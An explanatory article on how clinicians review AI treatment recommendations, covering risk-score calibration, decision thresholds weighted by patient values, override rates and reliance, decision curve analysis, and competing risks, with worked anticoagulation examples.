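# Clinician review of AI treatment recommendations: weighing risk scores against patient values

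## What is a clinician checking when an AI suggests a treatment?

In clinician review of AI treatment recommendations, a doctor, nurse or pharmacist (the reviewer) looks at what software has proposed for a patient and accepts, changes or rejects it before anyone acts on it. The software ranges from short statistical formulas to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can write out a diagnosis or treatment plan in prose.

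Regulators and health bodies expect a human to review AI recommendations. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have oversight measures that let people monitor them and step in, and the World Health Organization's guidance on large AI models stresses the involvement of qualified professionals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes a common-sense form of oversight called review and sign-off, in which the AI produces a candidate output and a human validates it, improves it where needed and signs. Requiring human review does not settle what the reviewer should check, which depends a good deal on what is on the screen.

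### Scores, alerts and plans

A risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient will have a given outcome within a given time. Suppose the software gives a 61-year-old man a 14% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. His doctor can see the event, the period and usually the inputs, so if his blood pressure was measured on a day when he was ill, she can correct the reading and run the score again. She cannot see from the score how much a statin would lower his risk, which side effects would bother him, or how high his risk must be for a daily pill to be worth taking (the decision threshold). She also cannot tell from a single score whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 14 of every 100 patients it places at 14% go on to have the event.

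An alert is a risk score with a fixed cut-off. Hospital software might scan every inpatient's pulse, temperature and blood results for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the estimated risk passes 10%, it puts a warning on the nurse's screen with a prompt to start treatment. Patients at 11% and 70% produce the same warning, and the nurse can't tell them apart unless the designers chose to display the probability. A patient at 9% produces no warning, so the nurse has no recommendation to review. Whoever set the cut-off weighed missed cases against false alarms for the whole hospital, before any of these patients arrived.

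LLMs give the most complete recommendations. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) cites Anupam Jena, an internist at Massachusetts General Hospital, who says physicians commonly describe a patient's profile and other conditions to a chatbot and ask what to do. For example, a doctor might describe an 84-year-old woman weighing 55 kg with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke by letting clots form in the heart. The chatbot might recommend starting the anticoagulant apixaban at 5 mg twice a day and rechecking kidney function in three months, with a paragraph of reasons and some references.

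A suggested treatment is in one way the easiest AI output to review, because it gives the doctor a drug, a dose and an argument she can dispute. But if the drug is meant to prevent stroke, the plan depends on the probability of stroke, an estimate of how much the drug reduces it, and a judgement that the reduction is worth the added risk of bleeding. The written argument may include none of these. She also cannot see which options the model passed over, or what it would have written if she had described the patient differently.

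The plan and the sepsis prompt are treatment recommendations because they name an action, unlike the 14%. The closer an output comes to an action, the more judgements it already contains, and the more of them the reviewer has to separate out to check it.

### How widely clinicians use these tools

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted among US physicians in January and February, found that 72% used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) Some uses are more closely tied to treatment than others. The most common was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), while 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The survey gives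 no comparable current figure for risk prediction, the oldest of the three kinds of output, and lists it only among the uses that physicians expect to have by the end of the year.

Better usage data exist for chatbots. OpenEvidence is a free service for clinicians that draws its answers partly from licensed medical journals and earns its money from drug and device advertising. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues studied its use in a paper for *JAMA* in October 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence. The paper offers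 no evidence on whether the answers were right or changed anyone's care.

It found that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. A clinician who asks because she does not know the area is less able than a specialist to notice a bad answer.

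Bagla et al. (2026) surveyed hospitalists, the doctors who look after inpatients, and found that two-thirds had taken up AI without institutional oversight, though most respondents used it in fewer than a quarter of their encounters. Some deployments do more than answer a doctor's questions. For example, Utah has begun to pilot AI-supported prescribing (Stanford Medicine, 2026).

### Three different jobs

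Return to the 84-year-old woman and the plan for apixaban. Her doctor could object to it on three quite separate grounds.

One is that the dose is wrong. The US label halves it to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and raised creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function. This patient meets the first two. A plan can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct facts, for instance by applying a trial in patients on dialysis to somebody with healthy kidneys. Most people who speak of a human check mean catching errors of fact or reasoning like these.

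A single reviewer is unlikely to catch some kinds of error. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, observes that clinicians can recognise an outright contradiction at the bedside, but that a gradual loss of calibration across a patient population went undetected in routine use of one sepsis model. Each of that model's scores could have looked plausible by itself. To find such a fault, someone has to compare many predictions with many outcomes.

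The doctor might instead have information that the model was not given. Suppose the patient takes over-the-counter ibuprofen for her knees, and it isn't in her record. Taking ibuprofen with an anticoagulant raises the risk of bleeding. The advice may have been good for the patient described in the query, and the reviewer adds what that description left out.

The clinician is also checking whether the treatment fits what the patient wants. One patient may have watched her sister live for eleven years after a stroke without being able to speak, and would accept a serious bleed to avoid the same. Her neighbour, whose chart is the same in every measurement, wants as few pills as possible and would rather accept the risk of a stroke. The two need different plans. Sánchez contrasts clinicians, who can draw out a patient's social circumstances and goals of care, with algorithms that work on digitised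 inputs, but labels both halves of the contrast as hypotheses that no direct comparison has tested. That caution seems right, because clinicians who can ask about a patient's wishes may not do so, or may misunderstand the answer. A model can also receive those wishes as input if somebody types them in.

These jobs call for different evidence. The apixaban dose has a right answer, so a researcher can give reviewers a set of plans with known errors and count how many they catch (a later section covers the results). Missing facts are a little harder to study, but a researcher can withhold a fact from the model, leave it where the reviewer could find it, and ask a panel of experts whether it should have changed the plan. Questions about values often have no single right answer. If a study scored both women's decisions against one correct plan, it would count one decision as a mistake even though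 it reflects what that woman wants. To judge this part of the review, a researcher has to find out what each patient cares about, independently of the reviewer, and then check whether the plan fits.

Research so far has focused heavily on questions with a known correct answer. Of the 140 studies collected by Strong and colleagues, 88 concerned diagnosis, often with a reference standard to score against, and only 26 concerned treatment decisions and planning. Four of those 26 defined success by what happened to patients in real care. Eight used measures such as accuracy or agreement, in some cases because it was hard to establish a single "correct" answer, and 16 used measures such as perceived usefulness, workload or trust (some studies used more than one type). A claim that clinicians and AI do well together therefore needs to specify the task. Good performance at spotting fractures on an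 X-ray with AI help is weak evidence that clinicians using AI will take an old woman's fears into account when deciding on an anticoagulant.

### What acceptance and rejection can show

Researchers who study how people use machine advice call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. They separate reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because a person can distrust a system and still have to depend on it. The distinction matters in practice because 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust in Strong and colleagues' review did so mainly through self-report, and a clinician's answer to "do you trust this tool?" does not show how she responds to its mistakes. These terms also developed largely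 outside the clinic. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis found with objective measures of appropriate reliance, 20 used novices.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a tired reviewer who never reads the plan, or one who lacks the knowledge to see the fault, will also accept wrong advice. Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the clinician does something wrong because the machine suggested it. For example, a doctor prescribes the suggested 5 mg even though the drug label, open in another window, contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a nurse sees that a patient is feverish and confused but waits because no sepsis alert has fired.

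An override is a reviewer's decision not to follow the AI's recommendation. Setting overrides and acceptances against the quality of the advice gives four possibilities:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error caught |

Hospitals can easily count the overrides in the right-hand column, because the software logs each one. The total does not measure how carefully people review recommendations, so a high rate is not a sign of independence, nor a low one of rubber-stamping.

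Three doctors could each review the same 100 AI recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and override 10. The first overrides the 10 wrong ones, and every patient gets the right treatment. The second overrides at random, so on average she catches one wrong recommendation, misses nine, and rejects nine good ones. If she replaces each good one with a worse treatment, 18 patients get the wrong treatment. The third overrides only good recommendations, so under the same assumption 20 patients do. All three doctors have an override rate of 10%, but the second and third did more harm than good, because only 10 patients would have had the wrong treatment without any review.

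In general, if *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, *c* the share of wrong advice that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of right advice that she rejects, then

override rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

and one observed number cannot pin down three unknown ones. Trends are no more informative. Suppose a reviewer who never rejects good advice sees her override rate fall from 10% to 2% over a year. Perhaps the model improved, so that only 2% of its advice is now wrong and she still catches all of it. Or perhaps the model is as bad as ever and she now catches one error in five. The log looks identical. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about agreement with the AI, the mirror image of the override rate: by itself it cannot show whether people were right to agree. What breaks the tie is outside information about which advice was wrong, or about what became of the patients.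 One sepsis study in Strong and colleagues' review tracked how often staff acted on alerts, and it also reported sepsis deaths adjusted for how ill the patients were, a check that the action rate could not provide.

The table leaves out errors of omission when the software gave no advice to accept or reject. A doctor who keeps the apixaban but halves the dose has accepted one part of the plan and overridden another, so each component of an LLM's output may need its own table. The table also doesn't show whether the doctor's alternative is better, and catching an error helps the patient only if it is.

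The deeper difficulty is that the rows assume somebody can label the advice as right or wrong. If the doctor of the neighbour who wants few pills talks it over with her and leaves out the anticoagulant, an auditor who compares charts with a guideline will probably record under-reliance, meaning that the doctor overrode good advice. If the doctor starts the drug without asking her, the same auditor will record a correct acceptance. To classify the two cases properly, the auditor would need to know what she wanted and how large a reduction in stroke risk she would give up without the drug.

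## How does a risk score become a decision to treat?

Suppose the software also gives the 84-year-old woman a risk score of 4%, her chance of a stroke in the next year without an anticoagulant. Trials can estimate how much the drug would lower that risk and how much bleeding it would cause, but not how bad a stroke or a bleed would be for her. Anyone who turns the score into a recommendation has made an assumption about how bad each would be, whether or not the software displays it.

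### Treating a disease that may not be there

The simplest case is one where the patient either has a disease or doesn't, and the doctor must decide before she finds out. Take the sepsis alert. Early treatment does a lot of good to a patient who has sepsis, and brings a patient who doesn't have it only side effects. Call the benefit to the first patient *B* and the harm to the second *H*. Both are differences in utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is to a particular person (usually from 0 for death to 1 for full health). If *p* is the probability of sepsis, then treating brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The doctor should treat when the benefit is larger:

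*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) ranks it among the most significant advances in medical decision-making, but reports that few clinicians use it at the bedside.

If treating a patient with sepsis does nine times as much good as a needless treatment does harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The hospital alert described earlier used that cut-off, so whoever chose it accepted a nine-to-one ratio, perhaps without noticing. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) applies the same calculation to prostate biopsies. A doctor who recommends a biopsy once the risk of high-grade cancer passes 10% regards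 a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Moving the cut-off to 5% raises the ratio to 19, and moving it to 30% lowers it to 2.3. A designer who adjusts a cut-off by a few percentage points to reduce false alarms may therefore substantially change how the alert weighs benefit against harm.

Doctors can also put off the decision and order a test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for this. Below the lower one (the testing threshold), the doctor withholds treatment without testing, and above the upper one (the test-treatment threshold), she treats without testing. Between them, she tests first and acts on the result. A reviewer who sees a sepsis score of 12% might therefore do best to wait for another blood result before accepting or rejecting the prompt.

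### Preventing something that hasn't happened yet

The woman with atrial fibrillation isn't having a stroke now, and everyone who takes an anticoagulant runs the risk of bleeding, including those who were going to have a stroke. For prevention it is easier to write the rule in terms that trials report. Let *p* be the risk of the outcome without treatment and *e* the relative risk reduction, the share of those outcomes that treatment prevents. Then *p* × *e* is the absolute risk reduction. Let *h* be the added risk of serious harm from the treatment, and *w* the number of times worse the patient finds the outcome than the harm. Treat when

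*p* × *e* × *w* > *h*, or equivalently when *p* > *h* / (*e* × *w*)

This agrees with the first formula. The people who "have the disease" are now those who would have the stroke if nobody treated them. Each gains an average of *e* × *w* from treatment and loses *h*, so *B* is *e* × *w* − *h*. Everyone else only loses *h*, so *H* is *h*. Substituting these into *H* / (*H* + *B*) gives *h* / (*e* × *w*).

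Here is an illustrative example, with round numbers that shouldn't guide anyone's care. The woman's yearly risk of stroke is 4%, the anticoagulant prevents 65% of strokes (*e* = 0.65), and it adds 1.5 percentage points to her yearly risk of a serious bleed. Among 1,000 women like her, 40 would have a stroke within the year without the drug. Giving it to all of them would prevent 26 strokes and cause 15 serious bleeds. Whether that is a good trade depends on *w*:

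| How bad she finds a stroke, compared with a serious bleed | *w* | Threshold | Choice at a risk of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 0.5 | 4.6% | No anticoagulant |
| Equally bad | 1 | 2.3% | Anticoagulant |
| Three times as bad | 3 | 0.8% | Anticoagulant |

So the same score supports opposite choices, and a more accurate score wouldn't settle which one to make. The break-even value of *w* at 4% is about 0.58. Few people would give a stroke a weight lower than that, although a woman who once nearly died of a stomach bleed might. The woman whose sister lost her speech could easily give it a weight of 3.

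Her neighbour, who wants as few pills as possible, fits the table less well because she dislikes the treatment itself. The burden of taking it can be counted as a harm. If she thinks taking tablets twice a day for a year is as bad as another 1.5-point risk of a serious bleed, *h* becomes 3 points. Her threshold is then 4.6%, even if she finds strokes and bleeds equally bad, so she would decline too.

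All of these women would take the drug at a risk of 10%, and none would at 0.5%. Their wishes change the decision only when the score falls between their thresholds, which here range from about 0.8% to 4.6%. A reviewer with little time could use that range to decide which patients most need a conversation about what they want. A later section covers how she might find *w*.

Some doctors may find it more natural to think in numbers of patients. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues express the same threshold as a number needed to treat, meaning the most people you would be willing to treat to prevent one event. With *w* = 1 the threshold is 67, because treating 67 women for a year causes about one extra serious bleed. With *w* = 0.5 it is 33. At a stroke risk of 4%, the doctor has to treat 38 women to prevent one stroke, which is acceptable if *w* = 1 but too many if *w* = 0.5.

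Djulbegovic and colleagues used trial data to work out when patients who had finished 6 or 12 months of anticoagulant treatment for a clot in a leg or lung should continue it. Clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, a relative risk reduction of 81%, but rivaroxaban raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. A patient who considers a clot and a bleed equally bad should continue if her risk of another clot is above 5.9%. Earlier research suggested that most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. The average patient in the trial was above all three thresholds, but a patient with a 3% risk would be above only the lowest.

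The paper also shows the effect of using the wrong formula. If you define the second clot as the "disease" to be diagnosed and also use its 7.1% risk to measure the harm the disease does, you count that risk twice. The treatment threshold then comes out at 83%, which is higher than any doctor would wait for before treating.

The prevention formula assumes that the drug removes the same share of the risk in everybody and that the trial's figure for harm applies to this patient. The second assumption is doubtful for a frail woman of 84 (the next section covers adjusting for age and other illness). The formula also assumes that she cares only about how likely and how bad each outcome is. Real decisions often depart from this, and Djulbegovic and colleagues cite some evidence that models based on regret better describe doctors' actual thresholds. A patient might mind a bleed caused by a pill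 she agreed to take more than an equally bad spontaneous bleed. That isn't obviously a mistake, and a doctor can allow for it by using a lower *w*.

### When the score itself is off

This reasoning treats *p* as the patient's actual risk, which is safe only if the model is well calibrated. A model can rank higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones, a property called discrimination, without being well calibrated. For example, doubling every score from a well-calibrated model would preserve the ranking but make the probabilities wrong.

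Suppose a model doubles the true risk, so that women who score 4% really have a 2% risk of stroke. Treating 1,000 of them prevents 13 strokes and causes 15 serious bleeds. A woman who finds the two equally bad should decline, since 2% is below her threshold of 2.3%, but her doctor sees 4% and prescribes. By applying the 2.3% threshold to the model's scores, the doctor is in effect using a true threshold of about 1.15%, which would be correct for someone who finds a stroke twice as bad as a bleed. Overestimating risk therefore affects treatment in the same way as assuming that patients fear the outcome more than they do. A reviewer who relied on the score would still reach the wrong decision, even after carefully asking the patient about her wishes.

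*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that were tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham discriminated very slightly better than QRISK2, so a comparison by discrimination alone would have favoured it, even though it overestimated risk and QRISK2 was well calibrated. With the same 20% cut-off, QRISK2 picked out 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham picked out 206. Nearly half of the men NICE Framingham picked out were included because of the model's error.

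Models become miscalibrated for several common reasons. Developers may build a model at a university hospital with many severe cases and sell it to a district hospital with few. Patients and treatments also change over the years. A model that is too complex for its data tends to overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones. Some developers also "balance" their training data so that patients with and without a rare outcome appear in similar numbers. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) tested this with a standard type of statistical model. Balancing did not improve discrimination, and it led to strong overestimates of the risk of the rarer outcome.

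The threshold formula also requires the risk without treatment. If some patients in the training data started taking a preventive drug during follow-up, and the developers didn't account for it, the score blends treated and untreated risk and will tend to be too low for this purpose.

An error in the score does the most harm near the treatment threshold, where a small shift can change the decision. Good calibration on average doesn't rule out such errors. A model can be right on average about 1,000 patients who score 4% and still be wrong about the very old, very light women among them. Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, the strictest of which requires the right risk for every combination of patient characteristics, and they call that level utopian. Buyers often lack even the basic figures. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores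 in cardiac surgery, notes that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

### Is the model worth using at all?

A hospital choosing a model has to judge it across many patients without asking each of them for a *w*. For this, researchers often use decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. They give each model a net benefit at a chosen threshold *t*:

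net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − (false positives / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

*N* is the number of patients. Patients above the threshold are true positives if they have the disease or will have the outcome, and false positives otherwise. The first threshold formula sets *t* equal to *H* / (*H* + *B*), so *t* / (1 − *t*) equals *H* / *B*, the harm of one needless treatment as a share of the benefit of one useful treatment.

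Vickers and colleagues use an invented study of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. A second test would find 40% of those cancers and correctly clear 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it would find 40 cancers and lead to 90 needless biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, each needless biopsy cancels out a ninth of a cancer found, so the test scores 40 − 10 = 30 per 1,000, a net benefit of 0.03. A biopsy for everyone scores 100 − 100 = 0. At a threshold of 5%, each needless biopsy cancels out only a nineteenth, so the test scores about 35 and a biopsy for everyone about 53. The test is therefore worth having for men whose values put their threshold at 10%, but men whose values put it at 5% would do better to go straight to biopsy.

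A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds. If one model has the highest net benefit at every threshold a reasonable patient might choose, the hospital can adopt it without settling whose values are right. Vickers and colleagues warn that the curve can't show which threshold to use and isn't meant for decisions about individual patients.

The method still depends on assumptions about values. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) assumes that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment reflects how she weighs a false positive against a false negative. In the 2019 guide, the horizontal axis represents the doctor's preference, often after a talk with the patient. The formula is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from a published curve whose preferences it is meant to represent.

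Each point on the curve also applies one threshold to everybody and counts every true positive as equally valuable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, show that this can mislead even when two groups of patients share a threshold. In their constructed example, treatment adds 60 points of quality of life for a sick patient in the first group and 45 in the second. Needless treatment lowers quality of life by 4 points in the first group and 3 in the second, so the ratio of harm to benefit is the same and both groups have a threshold of 6.25%. The model misses 10% of the sick patients in the first group and only 2% in the second. Using the model gives a higher net benefit than treating everyone, but average quality of life is very slightly higher if everyone gets treatment.

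Wang and colleagues then checked a real model, SCORE2, which predicts cardiovascular events in Europeans. Overall, using the model with a 3% threshold did better than treating everyone, but it did better among women and worse among men. In the trials they used, cholesterol-lowering drugs reduced events by 28% in men and 15% in women, a ratio of 1.87. The overall result would have reversed only if that ratio were above 2.16, so it held narrowly. They chose the 3% threshold to produce a conflict between the sexes, so the example shows that the problem can arise but gives little idea of how often.

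### The argument against built-in thresholds

In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* commentary, Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski argued that it is wrong to let a software company fix a threshold that depends on the patient's values. Many medical AI systems, like the sepsis alert, first produce a probability and then use a cut-off to turn it into a recommendation. In cancer screening, the cut-off between "recall this patient" and "no further action" is set by weighing missed cancers against false alarms. They argued that because patients weigh these differently, applying a single cut-off to everyone disregards their right to have their own values govern their care. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about the commentary, points out that the doctor usually sees neither the probability nor the cut-off.

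The first step is simple arithmetic. The claim that patients differ enough to matter is empirical, and the clot patients are decent evidence for it, at least in that setting. Their views ranged from weighting a bleed and a clot equally to considering one clot as bad as 22 bleeds. The remaining premise, that the patient's trade-off should govern the decision, is ethical, and few doctors would openly reject it.

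Birch and colleagues used breast cancer screening to set out six possible pathways. They come from crossing who applies the threshold with whether the patient's values play a part:

| Who applies the threshold | Patient's values included | Patient's values left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician, using the AI's probability | Worth developing | Ignores what the patient wants |
| AI, with a clinician who can overturn it | Worth developing | Ignores what the patient wants |
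| AI alone | Respects values but lacks human input | Lacks both |

A clinician takes part in four of the six pathways, yet two of those four fail. For example, a radiologist who can overturn the AI but knows nothing about the patient may catch a misread shadow. However, she can't tell whether the patient would rather risk an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer. Clinician review can take a patient's values into account only if the clinician knows what they are.

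Birch and colleagues' objection to the AI working alone with the patient's values is weaker because it rests on patients' attitudes. A Dutch survey found that the public did not support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist, and Birch and colleagues found that most respondents to their own survey of US patient-advocacy groups also wanted a human reader. They say only that this pathway is likely to undermine trust at present, and attitudes may change.

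They suggest collecting values with a questionnaire, like those financial advisers use to gauge an investor's appetite for risk. A patient might rate how strongly she agrees that she would rather risk surgical complications for a benign tumour than miss a cancerous one. They acknowledge several difficulties. The wording of a question can change the answer. Someone who usually hates false alarms may want to be cautious this time, so the questionnaire needs to let patients say so. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble) and can't weigh it. Others have no preference or don't want to share it, so the system needs a sensible default threshold. The probability may look more precise than the training data justify, in which case a range would better reflect the uncertainty. Clinicians may also be unwilling or unprepared to do something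 harder than follow a preset cut-off.

Somebody still has to choose one default threshold for all the patients who don't answer, so the proposal reduces the problem of built-in thresholds but doesn't remove it.

### McDougall and value-flexible AI

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, made a related case about systems that rank whole treatments. Her example was Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to cancer doctors. It sorted treatments into green, amber and red groups, and ranked them by how long patients survived without their disease. McDougall objected that this ranking put length of life first, while some patients with terminal cancer would rather have comfort than more chemotherapy. She also worried that a ranked list looks like the right answer to a technical question, so neither doctor nor patient notices the value judgments in it.

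One could answer that the doctor and patient can still discuss the list and choose the amber option. McDougall thought this came too late. The patient's goals should drive the ranking from the start, and a patient who reacts to a finished list has less say than one who helped to shape it. She called for "value-flexible" AI, which would re-rank the options for each patient's goals and could prompt a doctor to ask about them. (Designers already had a practice called value-sensitive design, but it dealt mostly with values that a community shares.)

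The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. He argued that Watson supplies evidence, and the doctor and patient still decide. He also thought machine learning might be well placed to take account of individual preferences, certainly better than an overworked oncologist. But he feared that if it did, its advice would become opaque and no longer purely medical, and that doctor and patient could not responsibly rely on it.

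He is right about the opacity. If a system moves an anticoagulant from first place to third, the doctor needs to know whether that is because the patient's stroke risk is low or because of something she ticked on a form. That is a reason to display *p*, *e*, *h* and *w* separately and let her change *w* to see the effect. It doesn't justify leaving *w* out, because no ranking is purely medical, and even ranking by survival puts a value on survival. The line between advice and decision is also less clear than the reply suggests. In a later chapter, *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela accept that Watson supports doctors partly by producing the answer itself, and that its possible uses form a continuum up to full control. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, protested that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

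Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggested a way to test some of this. Researchers who study patient decision aids (leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments) measure value-congruence, meaning how well a patient's choice fits what she cares about. A study could compare value-congruence with and without the AI, which would help more than further argument about Watson's purpose.

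### What can be said for a fixed threshold

Birch and colleagues grant that a fixed threshold is simple to use. It is also consistent, since two patients with the same score get the same recommendation whichever doctor they see. This is a strong argument for a nurse who has thirty patients and a sepsis alert. A febrile, confused patient can't fill in a questionnaire, and most people would want treatment for sepsis at a fairly low probability anyway. The argument is much weaker for an anticoagulant that a woman may take for the rest of her life and has weeks to think about. Consistency also matters less here, because a fixed threshold gives two women with the same score the same recommendation even if they want different things.

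Another reply is that many patients have no settled preference. If a woman's *w* is 0.5 on Monday and 2 on Thursday, depending on how the doctor put the question, then tailoring the threshold to it adds noise. This is the most serious difficulty for both proposals. But it doesn't favour any particular fixed threshold, because a developer's cut-off is no closer to what an undecided woman wants. Her doctor can also check whether the change in *w* affects the decision. If her stroke risk is 10%, she should take the drug on either day, but if it is 4%, the answer depends on the day.

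When doctors set the threshold, their own preferences can also influence it. Vickers and colleagues observe that some doctors are more conservative about intervening and others more aggressive. A cautious doctor could therefore use her own *w* instead of the patient's, and nothing in the patient's record would show it. If the company publishes a fixed threshold, people can at least inspect it and object. A doctor who writes down the *w* she used, and why, gives a colleague or the patient the same chance.

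## When should age, other illness or facts the model lacks change the plan?

A doctor who knows what her patient wants still has to decide how far to trust the score. She might feel that 4% is too low for the woman with atrial fibrillation because the woman looked unsteady as she came in, or too high because the woman still swims every morning. Psychologists have compared judgements like these with formulas since the 1950s, and the judgements have rarely been more accurate. But a clinician who knows the right kind of fact can be much more accurate than the formula.

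### Clinicians, formulas and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about twenty studies that compared skilled people with simple formulas at tasks such as predicting students' grades or parole violations. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Clinical psychologists responded with "hostility and disbelief", according to a passage by Daniel Kahneman quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (2021).

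Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Mechanical prediction means any fixed procedure for turning data into a prediction, from a points score on a card to a neural network. On average, it was about 10% more accurate than clinicians. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the reverse was true in only 6% to 16%. Experienced clinicians fared no better against the formulas than novices, and clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview.

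Talking to a patient is the best way to learn what she wants, but a doctor who uses the conversation to predict her outcome may give too much weight to a vivid impression. The interview result casts some doubt on the expectation that human review will work because doctors can talk to patients.

More recent comparisons between clinicians and models are closer. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) covers about 130 patients in treatment for self-injury. Therapists predicted who would stop injuring themselves with 63% accuracy, compared with 67% for a machine-learning model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the therapist's prediction to the model didn't improve it, and therapists who felt more confident were no more accurate. In *Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation* (2024), two risk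 tools were better than health professionals at predicting who would die within a year. The professionals were better than the only tool for predicting further surgery on the amputation, though neither did well.

Most of this research is about how well people combine information. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the clinical and mechanical methods as two ways of combining a data set about a person. A clinician who has a decisive fact that the formula lacks is in a different position. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

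The broken leg is a good reason to depart from the formula because it is missing from the data, nobody doubts it, and its effect is obvious and large. It is missing because developers seldom have enough cases of a rare event to estimate its effect.

A reviewer can mistake a weak clue for a decisive fact. Suppose she sees 1,000 plans and, for 10 of them, knows a decisive fact that makes the plan wrong. If she changes only those, 10 patients do better. If she also changes 90 others on impressions that are right a third of the time, another 30 patients do better but 60 do worse, and the patients as a group would have been better off if she had changed nothing.

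### Dying of something else first

A patient with advanced lung cancer may have a high predicted risk of a heart attack but be unlikely to live long enough to have one. Death from another cause is called a competing risk because it prevents the event that the model predicts. Many standard models treat a patient who died of cancer in the third year of a study as if she had moved away that year and then had heart attacks at the same rate as the patients who stayed. The result is an estimate of what the risk would be if nobody died of anything else.

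Suppose such a model gives a patient a 20% risk of a heart attack or stroke in ten years, and he has a 40% chance of dying of something else in that time. If both hazards are constant and independent, his real risk is about 16%:

1. The chance that neither event happens in ten years is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so there is a 52% chance that one of them does.
2. The yearly rates are −ln(0.8) / 10 = 0.022 for a heart attack or stroke and −ln(0.6) / 10 = 0.051 for other deaths. Heart attacks and strokes therefore come first in 0.022 / (0.022 + 0.051), or about 30%, of the cases where something happens.
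3. 30% of 52% is about 16%.

Among 1,000 patients like him, 158 would have a heart attack or stroke, 362 would die of something else first, and 480 would be alive after ten years without having had either. A statin that prevented a quarter of the heart attacks and strokes would prevent about 40, rather than the 50 implied by the uncorrected score. As a rough shortcut, the doctor can halve the competing risk (here, to 20%) and lower the score by that proportion. This works because patients who die of other causes are, on average, at risk for about half the period.

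Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, built a version of QRISK3 that accounted for deaths from other causes and for how many serious illnesses each patient had. QRISK3 was then the recommended tool in England and Wales for deciding who should be offered a statin. The team tested the new version on 968,000 people. Of the men whose QRISK3 score was between 10% and 12.49%, 43.6% fell below the 10% treatment threshold under the new version.

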